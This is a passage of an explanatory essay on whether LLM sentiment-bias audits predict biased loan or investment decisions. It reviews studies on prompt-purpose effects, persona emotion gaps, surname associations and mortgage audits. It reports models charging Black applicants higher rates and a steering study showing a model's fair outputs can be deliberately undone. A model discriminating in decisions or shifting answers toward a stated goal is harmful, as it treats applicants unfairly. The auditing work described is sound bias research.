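If a classifier misses 30% of women's sad posts and 37% of men's, k is 0.70/0.63 − 1, or about 11%. The researchers found that k was above 10% in 48% of the combinations of model and mood, with the highest values around 50%. The formula compares a group of only women with a group of only men, so the distortion would be smaller in mixed groups.

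A bank that sorts complaints by tone might overlook unhappy men. The average distortion was only about 4% for "annoyed" and "frustrated", probably the most common moods in complaints, but 17% for "furious". These figures come from posts on an emotional-support platform, which are very different from letters to a bank, so they are at best a rough guide.

This bias could arise in a model that does not represent the writer's gender but classifies some writing styles more accurately than others, so it would be strange to describe it as a negative view of men. Customers whose messages the model misclassifies would still get worse service.

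### One transcript, two scores

For models that take instructions, the sentiment score can depend on what the user says the score is for. Phrases like "how the model perceives this company" or "how it perceives women" suggest instead that the test measures something fixed.

In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, score S&P 500 companies' earnings-call transcripts from 2022 to 2024 on a scale from −1 to 1. They used two prompts that were identical except that one included an extra sentence telling the model that the score would later help to predict the company's monthly stock return.

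To compare the scores, the researchers ranked the companies by score each month and calculated the return from buying the highest-scoring fifth and selling the lowest-scoring fifth. They did this separately for the months before and after October 2023, when the model's training data ends.

| Prompt | Before the knowledge cutoff | After the knowledge cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose stated | 1.552% a month | 2.269% a month |
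| Purpose not stated | 1.069% a month | 2.239% a month |
| Difference | 0.483 points | 0.030 points |

The difference in returns was statistically significant before the cutoff but not after it. The two portfolios could earn different returns only if the two prompts ranked the companies differently, so one sentence about purpose had changed the scores. Cao and colleagues conclude that this sentence led the model to draw on patterns from its training data that were related to later returns. If it had instead made the model read the transcripts more carefully, the advantage should have continued after the cutoff. If they are right, the scores reflected what the model had learned about the period as well as the managers' tone.

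Researchers found a similar result when they used scores for competitive pressure to predict earnings. Stating this purpose strengthened the scores' association with earnings before the cutoff but not after it.

This study didn't vary gender or race, and it tested one model that is now old. It does show that a prompted score depends on what the prompt asks for. If an auditor asks for "the sentiment of this statement" and a lender asks for "a sentiment score to help assess default risk", the model may give them different scores for the same letter, and perhaps different gaps between men and women. An audit of the first prompt therefore doesn't show what the second would produce.

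Models may still have stable associations despite this finding. People also change their answers when they learn what the answers are for. Cao and colleagues give the example of an assistant who summarises job interviews more generously after learning that the summaries will be used to judge the recruiters. The assistant may still favour some candidates in both cases. A bias audit therefore needs to measure whether the gap between groups remains when the overall scores change, which another recent experiment tested directly.

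### When the tone changes and the racial gap remains

AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026), in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, asked four small commercial and open models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano) to react to headlines from fact-checking websites. The models rated six aspects of emotion, such as mood, anger and fear, by choosing a positive, neutral or negative option for each. Some prompts contained only the headline, and others added a veracity label, a note that fact-checkers had confirmed it as true or false. Because models can favour whichever option comes first, the researchers ran every prompt with the options in all six orders and kept a rating only if at least four runs agreed.

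In a test of 1,000 false headlines where the models had no role to play, adding a note that the headline was false made the tone much more positive. Across the four models, positive ratings rose from 15% to 68% and negative ratings fell from 57% to 13%. Claude's "confident" ratings rose from 22% to 99.6%, but Nemotron's changes were smaller and mixed. Notes that a headline was true had little effect on any of the models.

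The researchers then had the models play twelve roles that differed in race, gender and age, using prompts that began "Pretend you are" and continued with a description such as "25-year-old Black male". The models gave each role's reactions to 300 false and 300 true headlines, with and without the label. Of the 92 usable comparisons between Black and White roles, 84 were statistically significant, and in 82 of those the models gave the Black role more negative emotions. Both exceptions were Claude's ratings after it was told that a headline was false.

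The odds of a more positive rating for a Black role were typically about 60% of those for a White role, both on the 42 headlines about race, immigration or policing and on the other 558. This counts against the innocent explanation that the models portrayed Black readers as more troubled by news about racism or policing.

Marking a headline as false changed the size of the gap in some models. The gap grew for GPT-5.4 mini on five of the six emotions. It narrowed or reversed for Claude, but nearly all of Claude's ratings were then positive, which left little room for any gap.

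These results are better evidence of a stable association than a flip rate is, because the gap has a consistent direction, appears in models from four companies and mostly remains after a large change in tone. But the ratings describe the emotions of an imagined Black person, not the model's attitude towards Black people. A model that portrays someone as angrier may be applying the old stereotype of Black people as angry, a possibility that AlDahoul and colleagues say deserves targeted testing. It doesn't follow that the model would describe that person as less honest or less able to repay a loan.

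### Asking about the person

Sentiment is most defensible as a measure of association when the prompt names a person and asks for the sentiment towards that person. The label then no longer concerns the share price, which removes most of the ambiguity about its target.

Elbouanani and colleagues put different politicians' names into the same sentences. One sentence describes a politician who "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict." The credit is the same whoever the politician is, so a good classifier should give the same label for every name. They prepared 150 positive, 150 neutral and 150 negative sentences, each in male and female versions.

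The lean against right-wing politicians was stronger in the larger models than in smaller ones from the same families, and the large Qwen model was more consistent across languages than the small one. Random instability is unlikely to produce this pattern.

The researchers also replaced the real politicians with invented people of the same gender, birth year and country. The labels then varied less and, in most cases, were slightly more accurate. Some of the original variation must therefore have come from what the models had learned about the real politicians, beyond their gender, age or nationality. The labels still varied somewhat with the invented names, which could be due to noise or associations with the names themselves.

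The correlations that Sheng and colleagues found support the same defence. When people rated sentences about someone's reputation, the sentiment and regard ratings had a correlation of 0.95. A target-level test with sentences like "Colleagues described her as careful" should therefore come much closer to measuring an association with women than a test with sentences about tariffs or pre-tax losses.

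A label about a named person can still reflect the model's estimate of what the writer meant. Journalists may use "ambitious" as a compliment for men more often than for women. A model that has learned this pattern could label "She is ambitious" as more critical than "He is ambitious" because it predicts that the writer is being more critical. This counts as an association here because the model links the same quality with approval for one group and disapproval for the other. But the label can't show whether the model would make the same link in its own judgements.

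FinBERT gives each sentence of financial news a single label, but an auditor could ask a general LLM for two, one for the company and one for the executive. If changing "he" to "she" lowers only the executive's label, the change more likely comes from what the model associates with the person. If it lowers only the company's label, the model may be predicting how investors would react.

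## Do biased sentiment scores or associations predict biased decisions?

Suppose a bank uses FinBERT to score the tone of its loan officers' notes and refuses applicants whose notes score too low. If the word "she" lowers a note's score, the bank refuses some women loans because of that bias, whatever the model associates with women.

Suppose a bank uses a general LLM to assess loan applications, and an auditor tests that LLM by asking it to label sentences from financial news. Those labels don't affect anyone's loan, so they matter only if models that produce biased labels also tend to make biased loan decisions. The degree to which a test result forecasts a related outcome is called predictive validity.

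When a sentiment score is an input to a decision, calculation can show how far the score's bias carries into the decision. Using the score as a proxy for the decision instead requires evidence that biased scores and biased decisions occur together.

### When the score is an input

In the five-model audit, single demographic swaps changed 0.58% of FinBERT's labels. Count a negative label as −1, a neutral one as 0 and a positive one as +1, and suppose that every change lowers the version about a woman by one step. Her average score over many sentences then falls by

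0.0058 × 1 = 0.0058

If some flips go the other way, the average falls by less. It could fall by more only if some labels dropped two steps, from positive to negative. The calculation also assumes that the bank uses labels. If it averages the model's probabilities instead, the shift could be larger, because probabilities can change even when the label doesn't.

For a fund that averages thousands of sentences to forecast a share price, a shift of 0.0058 on a scale from −1 to +1 would probably be too small to notice among larger errors. A loan decision is different because it has a cutoff. If each applicant's file contains 20 sentences and flips occur independently, about 11% of women's files contain at least one flipped label (1 − 0.9942²⁰), and the rest score the same as they would if the applicant were a man. Each flip lowers one of the 20 labels by one step, which lowers the file's average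 by 0.05. If the bank refuses everyone below 0.10, a woman whose file would have averaged 0.10 scores 0.05 after one flip and is refused.

How many women this affects depends on how many are near the cutoff. Suppose the files' averages roughly follow a bell curve, and the bank sets the cutoff so that it refuses 10% of men. If the averages have a standard deviation of 0.2, the bank would refuse about 10.6% of equally qualified women, or roughly 60 additional refusals for every 10,000 women. If the standard deviation is 0.1, more files are close to the cutoff, and the bank would refuse about 11.4%, or roughly 140 additional refusals. This would happen even though the model gave the same label to both versions of more than 99% of sentences.

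These numbers are only an illustration. FinBERT's rate comes from financial news and may be different for loan officers' notes, and it's not clear that any bank uses such a rule. A bank would probably also combine tone with income and debts. If tone made up a tenth of the total score, one flipped label would lower the total by 0.005, and far fewer applicants would cross the cutoff.

A fixed number of places can also turn small differences into large ones. Suppose a fund can support three of eight small businesses, and a model gives their owners these scores:

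| Owners | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.94, 0.94, 0.94, 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Women | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 |

The average gap is zero, but all three grants go to men. The rank-biserial correlation is a better measure here. It compares every man's score with every woman's. The man scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs and the woman in 4, so the correlation is 12/16 − 4/16 = 0.5 in favour of men.

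Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested how well such measures predict who gets selected. Ten LLMs scored resumes and student essays, and the researchers simulated a selection of the highest-scoring candidates. They then correlated each bias measure with the gap in selection rates between groups:

| Bias measure | Resumes | Essays |
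|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The average score gap predicted biased decisions well for essays but was nearly useless for resumes. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the resume scores were lopsided, with more extreme values, as in the example of the eight owners. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) reports a similar problem in a resume-ranking tool. Score differences and the share of candidates who stayed in the top ten showed no unevenness, which appeared only in measures of ranking. So even when a sentiment score is used directly in a decision, an auditor has to apply the firm's own selection rule to find out who is disadvantaged.

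### When the score is a proxy

Before chatbots became common, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether bias in word embeddings predicts bias in the applications that use them, in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers. A popular test for bias in them measures, for example, whether words for women are closer to family words than to career words. The researchers deliberately increased or reduced the bias in embeddings, built applications with them and checked whether the applications' bias changed too.

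One application identified whom a pronoun refers to, and the other detected hate speech. Across hundreds of trained models in English and Spanish, bias in the embeddings did not reliably correlate with bias in the applications. The clearest correlation was in the pronoun task, with one of the two kinds of embedding. That task and the embedding test both used common career words, so they were more alike than the other pairs of task and test.

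Later work suggests that this similarity matters. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with the words in the two tests matched. It found moderate to high correlations for pronouns but still little or none for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) took a measure of internal bias that had correlated strongly with bias in applications and recalculated it on different sentences. The correlation nearly disappeared (r² = 0.025). Sentences about tariffs and quarterly profits have little in common with a loan application, so these results give reason to doubt that labels on financial news would predict loan decisions.

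Those studies measured bias inside the model, whereas a sentiment label is an output. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared bias in different kinds of output. It tested seven chatbot-style models, three from the Llama 2 family and four from Google's Flan-PaLM family, for stereotypes about gender and occupation. One of its artificial "trick tests" asked whom "he" refers to in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. Another measured whether a male or a female word was more likely to follow "accountant is".

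They compared these with three tasks closer to ordinary use, which they call RUTEd evaluations (for "realistic use and tangible effects"). The models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and reading exercises for English learners. For 40 occupations, the researchers counted how often each model wrote about men and about women.

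They used the same three measures of bias in both kinds of test. One of them, neutrality, is the average distance from an even split:

neutrality = average over occupations of |share about men − share about women|

If 90% of a model's stories about accountants are about men, that occupation contributes |0.9 − 0.1| = 0.8. The other two measures show whether the model favours men overall and whether it follows stereotypes.

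Of the three Llama 2 models, the one with 13 billion parameters was the least biased on all three artificial tests. On the three realistic tasks, each scored with three measures, it was the least biased in two of the nine comparisons. A model picked at random would have been the least biased in three, on average. The Flan-PaLM results were similar.

This is a small study of models that are now old, and none of its realistic tasks was a decision. But the results of the realistic tasks also agreed little with each other. A model that wrote balanced bedtime stories might still write unbalanced reading exercises. If bias depends that much on the task, an artificial test can't predict it well, and even the results of a realistic test may not apply to a different task.

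### Chilean surnames

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, August 2026) is the most direct test of whether a model's associations predict how it treats people. It uses surnames from Chile, where some family names are much more common in wealthy neighbourhoods, to examine whether models that link these names with high status also give the people who have them better treatment. The paper calls this effect "decision leakage".

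The study used ten surnames associated with the elite, ten common surnames and ten rare ones. The rare names controlled for unusualness, because elite names also tend to be uncommon. Eight models from seven developers each answered 1,032 prompts, for a total of 8,256 responses. The design and analysis plan were fixed before the models ran.

One prompt measured association by giving a model a surname and requiring it to divide 100 points among possible outcomes, such as universities of different prestige. A second prompt did the same for types of secondary school. The association score is the average number of points the model gave to the high-status outcomes.

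The study measured treatment by having the models score 192 invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate had four kinds of relevant evidence. Each model scored the same candidate with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name, so a difference in scores could come only from the name or from randomness in the model's answers.

The table shows results for elite surnames minus results for common surnames. The decision effects are in standard deviations because some models used a much narrower range of scores than others.

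| Model | Association (points out of 100) | Decision effect (standard deviations) | Effect shown to be within ±0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 | No |
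| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 | No |

Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones. The exception, GPT-5.4 Nano, still gave them significantly more than it gave rare surnames. The associations therefore weren't just a reaction to unusual names.

The last column reports an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect larger than a margin fixed in advance, in either direction. A nonsignificant result in an ordinary test doesn't show that an effect is negligible, because the study may have been too small to detect it. For example, GPT-5.4 Nano's decision effect wasn't significantly different from zero, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −6.9 to +4.4 score points, so a sizeable bias in either direction remains possible. For Claude Sonnet 5, the interval ran only from −0.4 to +0.5.

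Five models passed. Llama 4 Maverick came closest to a real preference for elite names, with an effect of 0.095 standard deviations (p = 0.040). With eight models tested, one result like that is not surprising.

A margin of 0.10 standard deviations isn't negligible if there is a cutoff. If scores follow a bell curve and 10% of one group fall below the cutoff, lowering the other group's scores by that margin puts about 11.9% of them below it. The estimates for the five models that passed were much smaller, at most 0.031, which would put about 10.6% below the cutoff.

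Gemini 3.6 Flash had the clearest gap between association and treatment. Its 62-point association was the strongest of the eight models, but its decision effect was almost exactly zero. An auditor who saw only the association could reasonably have expected the model to favour elite candidates, which it did not do in these decisions.

The association score depends partly on whether the prompt lets a model decline to answer. In a version that allowed the answer that a surname isn't enough to infer anything, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen 3.7 Max declined every time, although they showed associations of about 40 points when they had to answer. Gemini inferred status for every elite surname and for no other surnames. So "the model associates this name with wealth" can mean that the model makes the inference even when it can decline, or that it does so only when it has to answer.

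### Why eight models say little about the correlation

Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.201 (p = 0.633). If there were no relationship, a correlation at least that far from zero would appear in about 63% of studies of this size.

However, the study also can't rule out a strong relationship. The standard formula for a 95% confidence interval first transforms the correlation, because correlations can't go beyond −1 or 1. With n models, it gives

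atanh(0.201) ± 1.96/√(n − 3) = 0.204 ± 0.877

Transforming the two ends back gives a range from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the true correlation could be strongly positive, zero or clearly negative. With only eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a useful correlation. Abdullah X acknowledges the imprecision and claims only that the study found no reliable relationship.

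The correlation also depends on the units. It is 0.201 in raw score points, but some models' scores were much more spread out than others'. The standardised effects in the table give a correlation of about −0.19. Because the sign changes with the units, the correlation is weak evidence in either direction.

In a finer analysis of 80 combinations of a surname pair and a model, the correlation was 0.065 (p = 0.565). This estimate is more precise, although combinations from the same model aren't fully independent. But most of the decision effects were so close to zero that they hardly varied except by chance, which no association score can predict. The equivalence tests are therefore better evidence than either correlation. They show that a strong association can exist with almost no effect on decisions, so a strong association doesn't imply biased decisions.

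The study's main decision prompts gave explicit weights for the evidence, which may have limited any effect of surnames. A smaller test without the weights showed no significant preference for elite names after correction for multiple testing. Abdullah X planned to repeat the runs and try an English-language version, but cancelled both because spending had reached $7.10, above a preset limit of $6.75. The study measured social status and did not test sentiment or involve loans.

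### Evidence that associations do predict decisions

The strongest opposing evidence comes from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how quickly people connect groups with qualities. In their version, a model gets a list of words such as "wedding" and "salary" and writes a name, "Julia" or "Ben", after each. The bias score is

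bias = (Julia's home words / all Julia's words) + (Ben's office words / all Ben's words) − 1

If the model assigns six home words and two office words to Julia, and one home word and five office words to Ben, the score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1, or about 0.58. A score of 1 means the model followed the stereotype every time, and 0 means it had no overall lean toward or against the stereotype.

Bai and colleagues then asked the models for related decisions. In one, the model wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and recommended which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Across eight models, both the associations and the decisions were biased for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

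They also tested whether GPT-4's association scores predicted its decisions. When the score rose by one unit, the odds of a decision against the marginalised group were about 2.7 times as high (a coefficient of 0.986, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.753 to 1.219). For example, if the chance of such a decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 73% at a score of 1. The effect is substantial, and the estimate is far more precise than the correlation in the Chilean study.

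The experiment's design makes the link stronger than an auditor should expect elsewhere. For this analysis, GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so it had just written "management – Ben" when it chose who should lead the management workshop. Some of the agreement may come from consistency with its own earlier answer. Bai and colleagues combined the tasks so that they could match each association with a decision, but separate sessions would have been a stricter test.

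The researchers also deliberately gave the two tasks the same content, because mismatched tests might have hidden a link in earlier studies. They acknowledge that this may make the decisions less realistic. GPT-4 invented the profiles itself, so it had almost no information besides the names. By contrast, a loan application includes income, debts and payment history, and the Chilean candidates similarly came with four kinds of evidence.

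GPT-4 was also less biased when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no than when it chose between two people. Many loan decisions are yes-or-no decisions about one applicant, but a lender with limited funds may have to rank applicants against each other.

The two studies also measured different relationships. Bai and colleagues found that, within one model, the prompts with more stereotyped associations also had more stereotyped decisions. The correlation of 0.201 in the Chilean study is across models, and measures whether those with stronger associations also make more biased decisions. The first relationship can hold without the second, just as people might eat more on days when they exercise more, even if the people who exercise most don't eat the most.

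Bai and colleagues' paper includes evidence against using sentiment to screen models for bias. In one of three established tests they ran before their own, GPT-4 wrote text about various social groups, and the sentiment was similar for all of them. An auditor who relied on that test would have passed a model that went on to recommend Black candidates for secretarial jobs and White candidates for executive ones.

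*What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog about an earlier version of the paper, objects more generally that researchers can always construct prompts that reveal unwanted correlations, because models learn so many from text. The post suggests asking how likely a task is to occur in practice. By that standard, a ranking of real job applicants is more informative than a question about who should lead a wedding workshop.

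*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models for biased associations and biased decisions, and found both in all ten. The researchers described two writers to the models, one who used standard German and one who used a dialect such as Bavarian. The models linked the dialect writer with words such as "uneducated". When they had to send one writer to a career-fair stall for farmworkers and the other to a stall for psychiatrists, they tended to send the dialect writer to the farmworkers' stall.

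This supports the view that models' associations often match their decisions, but friendliness was an exception. Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendly. The models' decisions matched that stereotype, but in the association test the models linked dialect speakers with unfriendliness. The associations would therefore have correctly predicted the decisions about education but not those about friendliness.

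Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, point out that the well-known negative results come from measures of a model's internal numbers. Newer tests, which prompt a model and examine its answers, may predict decisions better. In Bai and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-4's word associations predicted its decisions better than embeddings did. This strengthens the case for sentiment labels, which are also outputs. But Lum and colleagues' artificial tests predicted nothing, even though they also used the models' outputs or the probabilities behind them.

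Researchers at Apple found very strong links between a model's bias before and after they adapted it with a prompt, when the task stayed the same. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), the correlation was at least 0.94 for gender in a pronoun task, and at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion in question answering. An earlier paper, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), reports that the link stayed strong even when the prompt told the model to be fair or to be biased. These results suggest that rewording the instructions doesn't easily remove a bias. They don't show that bias in one task predicts bias in another, which an auditor would need to know to infer biased loan decisions from biased news labels.

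Most of these models also answered immediately, while many current ones reason first. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used Bai and colleagues' word test and found that reasoning lowers the measured bias in some cases. If reasoning changes associations and decisions by different amounts, a link between them found without reasoning may not hold when models reason.

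The evidence suggests that an association is most likely to predict a decision when the two tasks have similar content, when the model compares people directly, and when it has little other information about them. If the test measures sentiment in financial news and the decision is about a loan application, usually none of these conditions holds.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured demographic bias in both financial sentiment and a lending or investment decision in the same models. Among the closest studies, the five-model audit tested only labels, and *Fin-Bias* (2026) tests financial decisions for bias that comes from human analysts' opinions. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) cites one group of papers on how company names affect sentiment and another on models' investment preferences, but these papers are about companies, and most cover only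 one of the two biases.

The experiment would not be hard to run:

1. Write several hundred loan applications, each with an income, debts, a payment history and a short note by a loan officer. Make most of them borderline, because a strong applicant will get the loan anyway. Prepare a version about a man and a version about a woman, plus a version with a placebo swap.
2. In separate sessions, ask each model to label sentences from financial news, to label the loan officer's note, to label the note's sentiment towards the applicant, and to decide on the loan. Separate sessions prevent one answer from influencing another.
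3. For each model and task, calculate the average difference between the versions about men and about women, keeping its direction, and compare it with the effect of the placebo swap.
4. Test whether the sentiment gaps predict the loan gaps, both between models and between applications within a model.

Including three sentiment tasks would show how similar a test has to be to the decision to predict its bias. If the sentiment gap in the notes predicts the loan gap but the gap in the news doesn't, audits like the five-model one are using the wrong text. If none of the three predicts it, the problem is with sentiment itself.

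The comparison would need many more than eight models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, a study needs about 29 models, and for a correlation of 0.3 it needs about 85. Those numbers are too low, since models from the same developer tend to resemble each other and so add less information than independent ones.

Noise in the measurements makes the task harder. The correlation that a study observes is roughly

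observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability is the correlation between a measurement and a repeat of that measurement. If both gaps have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 shows up as 0.3. Gaps close to zero are especially unreliable because they are mostly noise. The researchers should therefore estimate reliability by calculating each gap twice, from separate halves of the applications, before concluding that the two biases are unrelated.

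A correlation would be enough to justify a screening test, but it wouldn't show that the same association causes both biases. To test that, researchers could adapt the method Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used on embeddings, training copies of an open model to have larger or smaller sentiment gaps and checking whether the loan gaps also change. If the loan gaps stayed the same, correcting the sentiment scores wouldn't make the loan decisions less biased.

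An investment version could replace the applicant with a chief executive, and the loan with a decision about how much of the company's stock to buy. Neither version would cost much. The responses in the Chilean study's main dataset cost $3.08 in total, so at the same price per response, 30 models could answer 10,000 prompts each for about $110. Full loan applications would cost somewhat more because the prompts would be longer.

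## What do tests of the lending decision itself show?

Auditors who measure only sentiment are trying to predict demographic gaps in loan decisions. Several researchers have instead measured those gaps directly with decision audits, which ask a model for a decision and change only the demographic cue. Models from 2024 set higher interest rates for Black applicants. Newer models mostly treated matched applicants alike, even where their internal states encoded race.

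### Interest rates in models from 2024

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested five open models current in July 2024. Their simplest prompt told the model it was a loan officer and that a Black or White man with a certain credit score had walked into the bank. It then asked the model for an interest rate or a yes-or-no decision on the loan. A fuller prompt described a mortgage application, stating the applicant's race, income, credit score, and debts relative to income, as well as the loan amount and its size relative to the home's value.

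The researchers generated 197 such applications to resemble real ones from 2019. They allowed only numbers or a yes or no as answers and switched off randomness, so any difference within a pair came from the change of wording. The study has no placebo swaps, but random instability should mostly cancel out in the gaps below, which are averages and keep the same direction.

The table shows how much more interest each model charged the Black applicant, in percentage points. A negative number means the White applicant paid more. In the last column, the prompt gave the applicant's university instead of his race. It was either Howard University, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young University (BYU), where fewer than 1% of students are Black.

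| Model | Credit score and race | Full application and race | Full application and university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Command R | −0.97 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Command R+ | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

When given a full application that stated the applicant's race, all five models quoted the Black applicant a higher interest rate. Llama 3.1 70B's gap of 0.32 percentage points would cost about $900 in the first year on the average loan of $285,000. Cook and Kazinnik cite a study of US mortgages that found a gap of about 0.07 points after adjusting for similar financial details, and four of the five models had larger gaps. The gaps were also uneven across pairs of applicants. Llama 3.1 70B quoted both applicants the same rate in 83% of pairs, so its average gap comes from the other 17%, where the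 rates differed by nearly two points on average.

The direction of the racial gap in Command R changed with the prompt. The model charged White applicants almost a full point more than Black applicants when it had only the credit score, but charged Black applicants 0.23 points more when it had the full application. When the prompt also told it to act as a White loan officer, it again charged White applicants more, by 0.80 points.

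The paper's introduction describes minority applicants as less likely to get a loan or as getting worse terms, but its graph of approvals, which covers only Mistral, shows the opposite pattern for approval. At credit scores below about 600, Mistral was more confident about approving the Black applicant than the White one, though it also quoted him a higher rate. Above about 650, the differences nearly disappeared. Refusing someone a loan and overcharging them are different harms, so an audit should test for both.

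To find out how the models registered race internally, Cook and Kazinnik computed concept intensity scores. These measure how strongly a model's internal state at a given layer represents a particular idea. The method has four steps:

1. Write pairs of sentences that differ only in the racial word, such as "A Black man with bad credit applied for a loan" and the same sentence about a White man.
2. Run both sentences through the model and subtract one set of internal numbers from the other at every layer.
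3. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the direction that best summarises these differences across all the pairs.
4. For any new text, measure how far the internal numbers point in that direction.

Suppose a toy model has two numbers per layer, where real models have thousands. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the internal state is (2, 1), the score is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0.

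The score peaked sharply at the word "Howard" or "BYU" and stayed near zero for the rest of the sentence. The models had therefore encoded the university as a sign of race, although the prompt never mentioned race. The peak is much more direct evidence of encoding than a changed label, but it doesn't show that the models have a low opinion of Black people. The gaps in interest rates between universities may also reflect religion, since most BYU students are Latter-day Saints.

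To reduce the gaps, the researchers then added a small multiple of the same direction to the model's internal state for applicants of one race only. They searched for the multiple that made the two groups' interest rates most alike. The average size of the gaps fell by 33% across all models and prompts. In the best case, Mistral's gap fell by 72%, from 0.14 points to 0.04, while Llama 3.1 8B's small gap on full applications barely changed.

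The 33% may be an overestimate, because the researchers chose the multiple and measured the improvement on the same applications. A lender would also have to know each applicant's race to decide whose application to adjust. A stronger correction can make the model's predictions worse, so *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026), which uses a related method, rechecks accuracy at every strength.

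Command R's loan decisions are the hardest to infer from sentiment alone, because the model favoured Black applicants under one loan prompt and White applicants under another. A single sentiment gap could have matched at most one of those results.

### Equal approvals, different internal states

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied mortgage approvals by Gemma 3, a newer, open Google model with 12 billion parameters. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, county and ratio of loan to home value, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. Gemma had to answer with one letter, A to approve or B to deny.

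Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs. In 12 of these, Gemma approved only the applicant with the White name, and in the other 10, only the applicant with the Black name. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.5 to +0.7 percentage points, so a large gap is very unlikely for applications like these. Under the rule from the five-model sentiment audit, all 22 pairs would count as bias, for a flip rate of 1.5%, more than twice FinBERT's.

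Inside the model, the two versions did differ. At each layer, the researchers took the internal state at the last token, where the model forms its answer, and averaged the difference over all the pairs:

μ = average over pairs of (state with Black name − state with White name)

The length of this difference grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then dropped to about 8 in the last one. Much of the growth may reflect larger numbers throughout the later layers, because the difference was only about 1% of the whole internal state both at layer 24, where the growth began, and at layer 46, where it peaked.

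A difference inside a model may have no effect on what it decides. To test this, the researchers used activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it processes a text, without retraining it:

steered state = original state + α × μ

The researchers took 32 applications with White names that Gemma had approved and pushed the model's internal states towards the average for applications with Black names. The number α sets the strength of the push, and reversing its sign reverses the direction. In layers 18 to 24, the strongest push turned almost all of the 32 approvals into denials. Pushes in the early and late layers had little effect.

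They then took the difference from layer 46, where steering had little effect, and added it at layer 24. With α at 10, all 32 approvals became denials. The late layers evidently still contained information that could change a decision, but the network no longer used it by that point.

Steering might reverse decisions just by disturbing the model, so the researchers also ran placebo comparisons using pairs of names from the same racial group. The differences were much smaller and reversed far fewer approvals, so changing a name within a racial group doesn't have the same effect. But a smaller difference also steers the model less, so a placebo scaled up to the same length would have been a stricter control.

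The asymmetry of the results is better evidence that the pushes did more than disturb the model. Pushing applications with Black names towards the White-name average changed decisions much less than equally strong pushes the other way. Pushes in either direction turned few denials into approvals. But this asymmetry did not appear in every model. In Qwen2.5, steering mostly affected applications with Black names. In Llama 3.1, it made the output incoherent and did not reliably change decisions. Both models had approved the two groups at similar rates before steering.

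The size of the pushes limits what we can conclude from these reversals. The strongest push was 40 times the average difference that changing a name produces. If that difference is about 1% of the internal state, the push was about 40% of it. No applicant's name has an effect that large, and the decisions were equal at the normal size. Tripathy and Buckmann also showed that someone could deliberately undo Gemma's fair behaviour.

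An attempt to trace the racial signal to specific features using sparse autoencoders failed. These tools break a model's internal state into thousands of features, each active for only some inputs and ideally with a recognisable meaning. The features that differed most between matched applications had no apparent connection with race. The signal may be spread across many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small to isolate it.

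Changing what a model encodes doesn't necessarily change how it treats people either. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) tested language models that make recommendations, suppressing the internal direction that best separated female prompts from male ones. The internal differences shrank, but the differences between the recommendations did not shrink to match.

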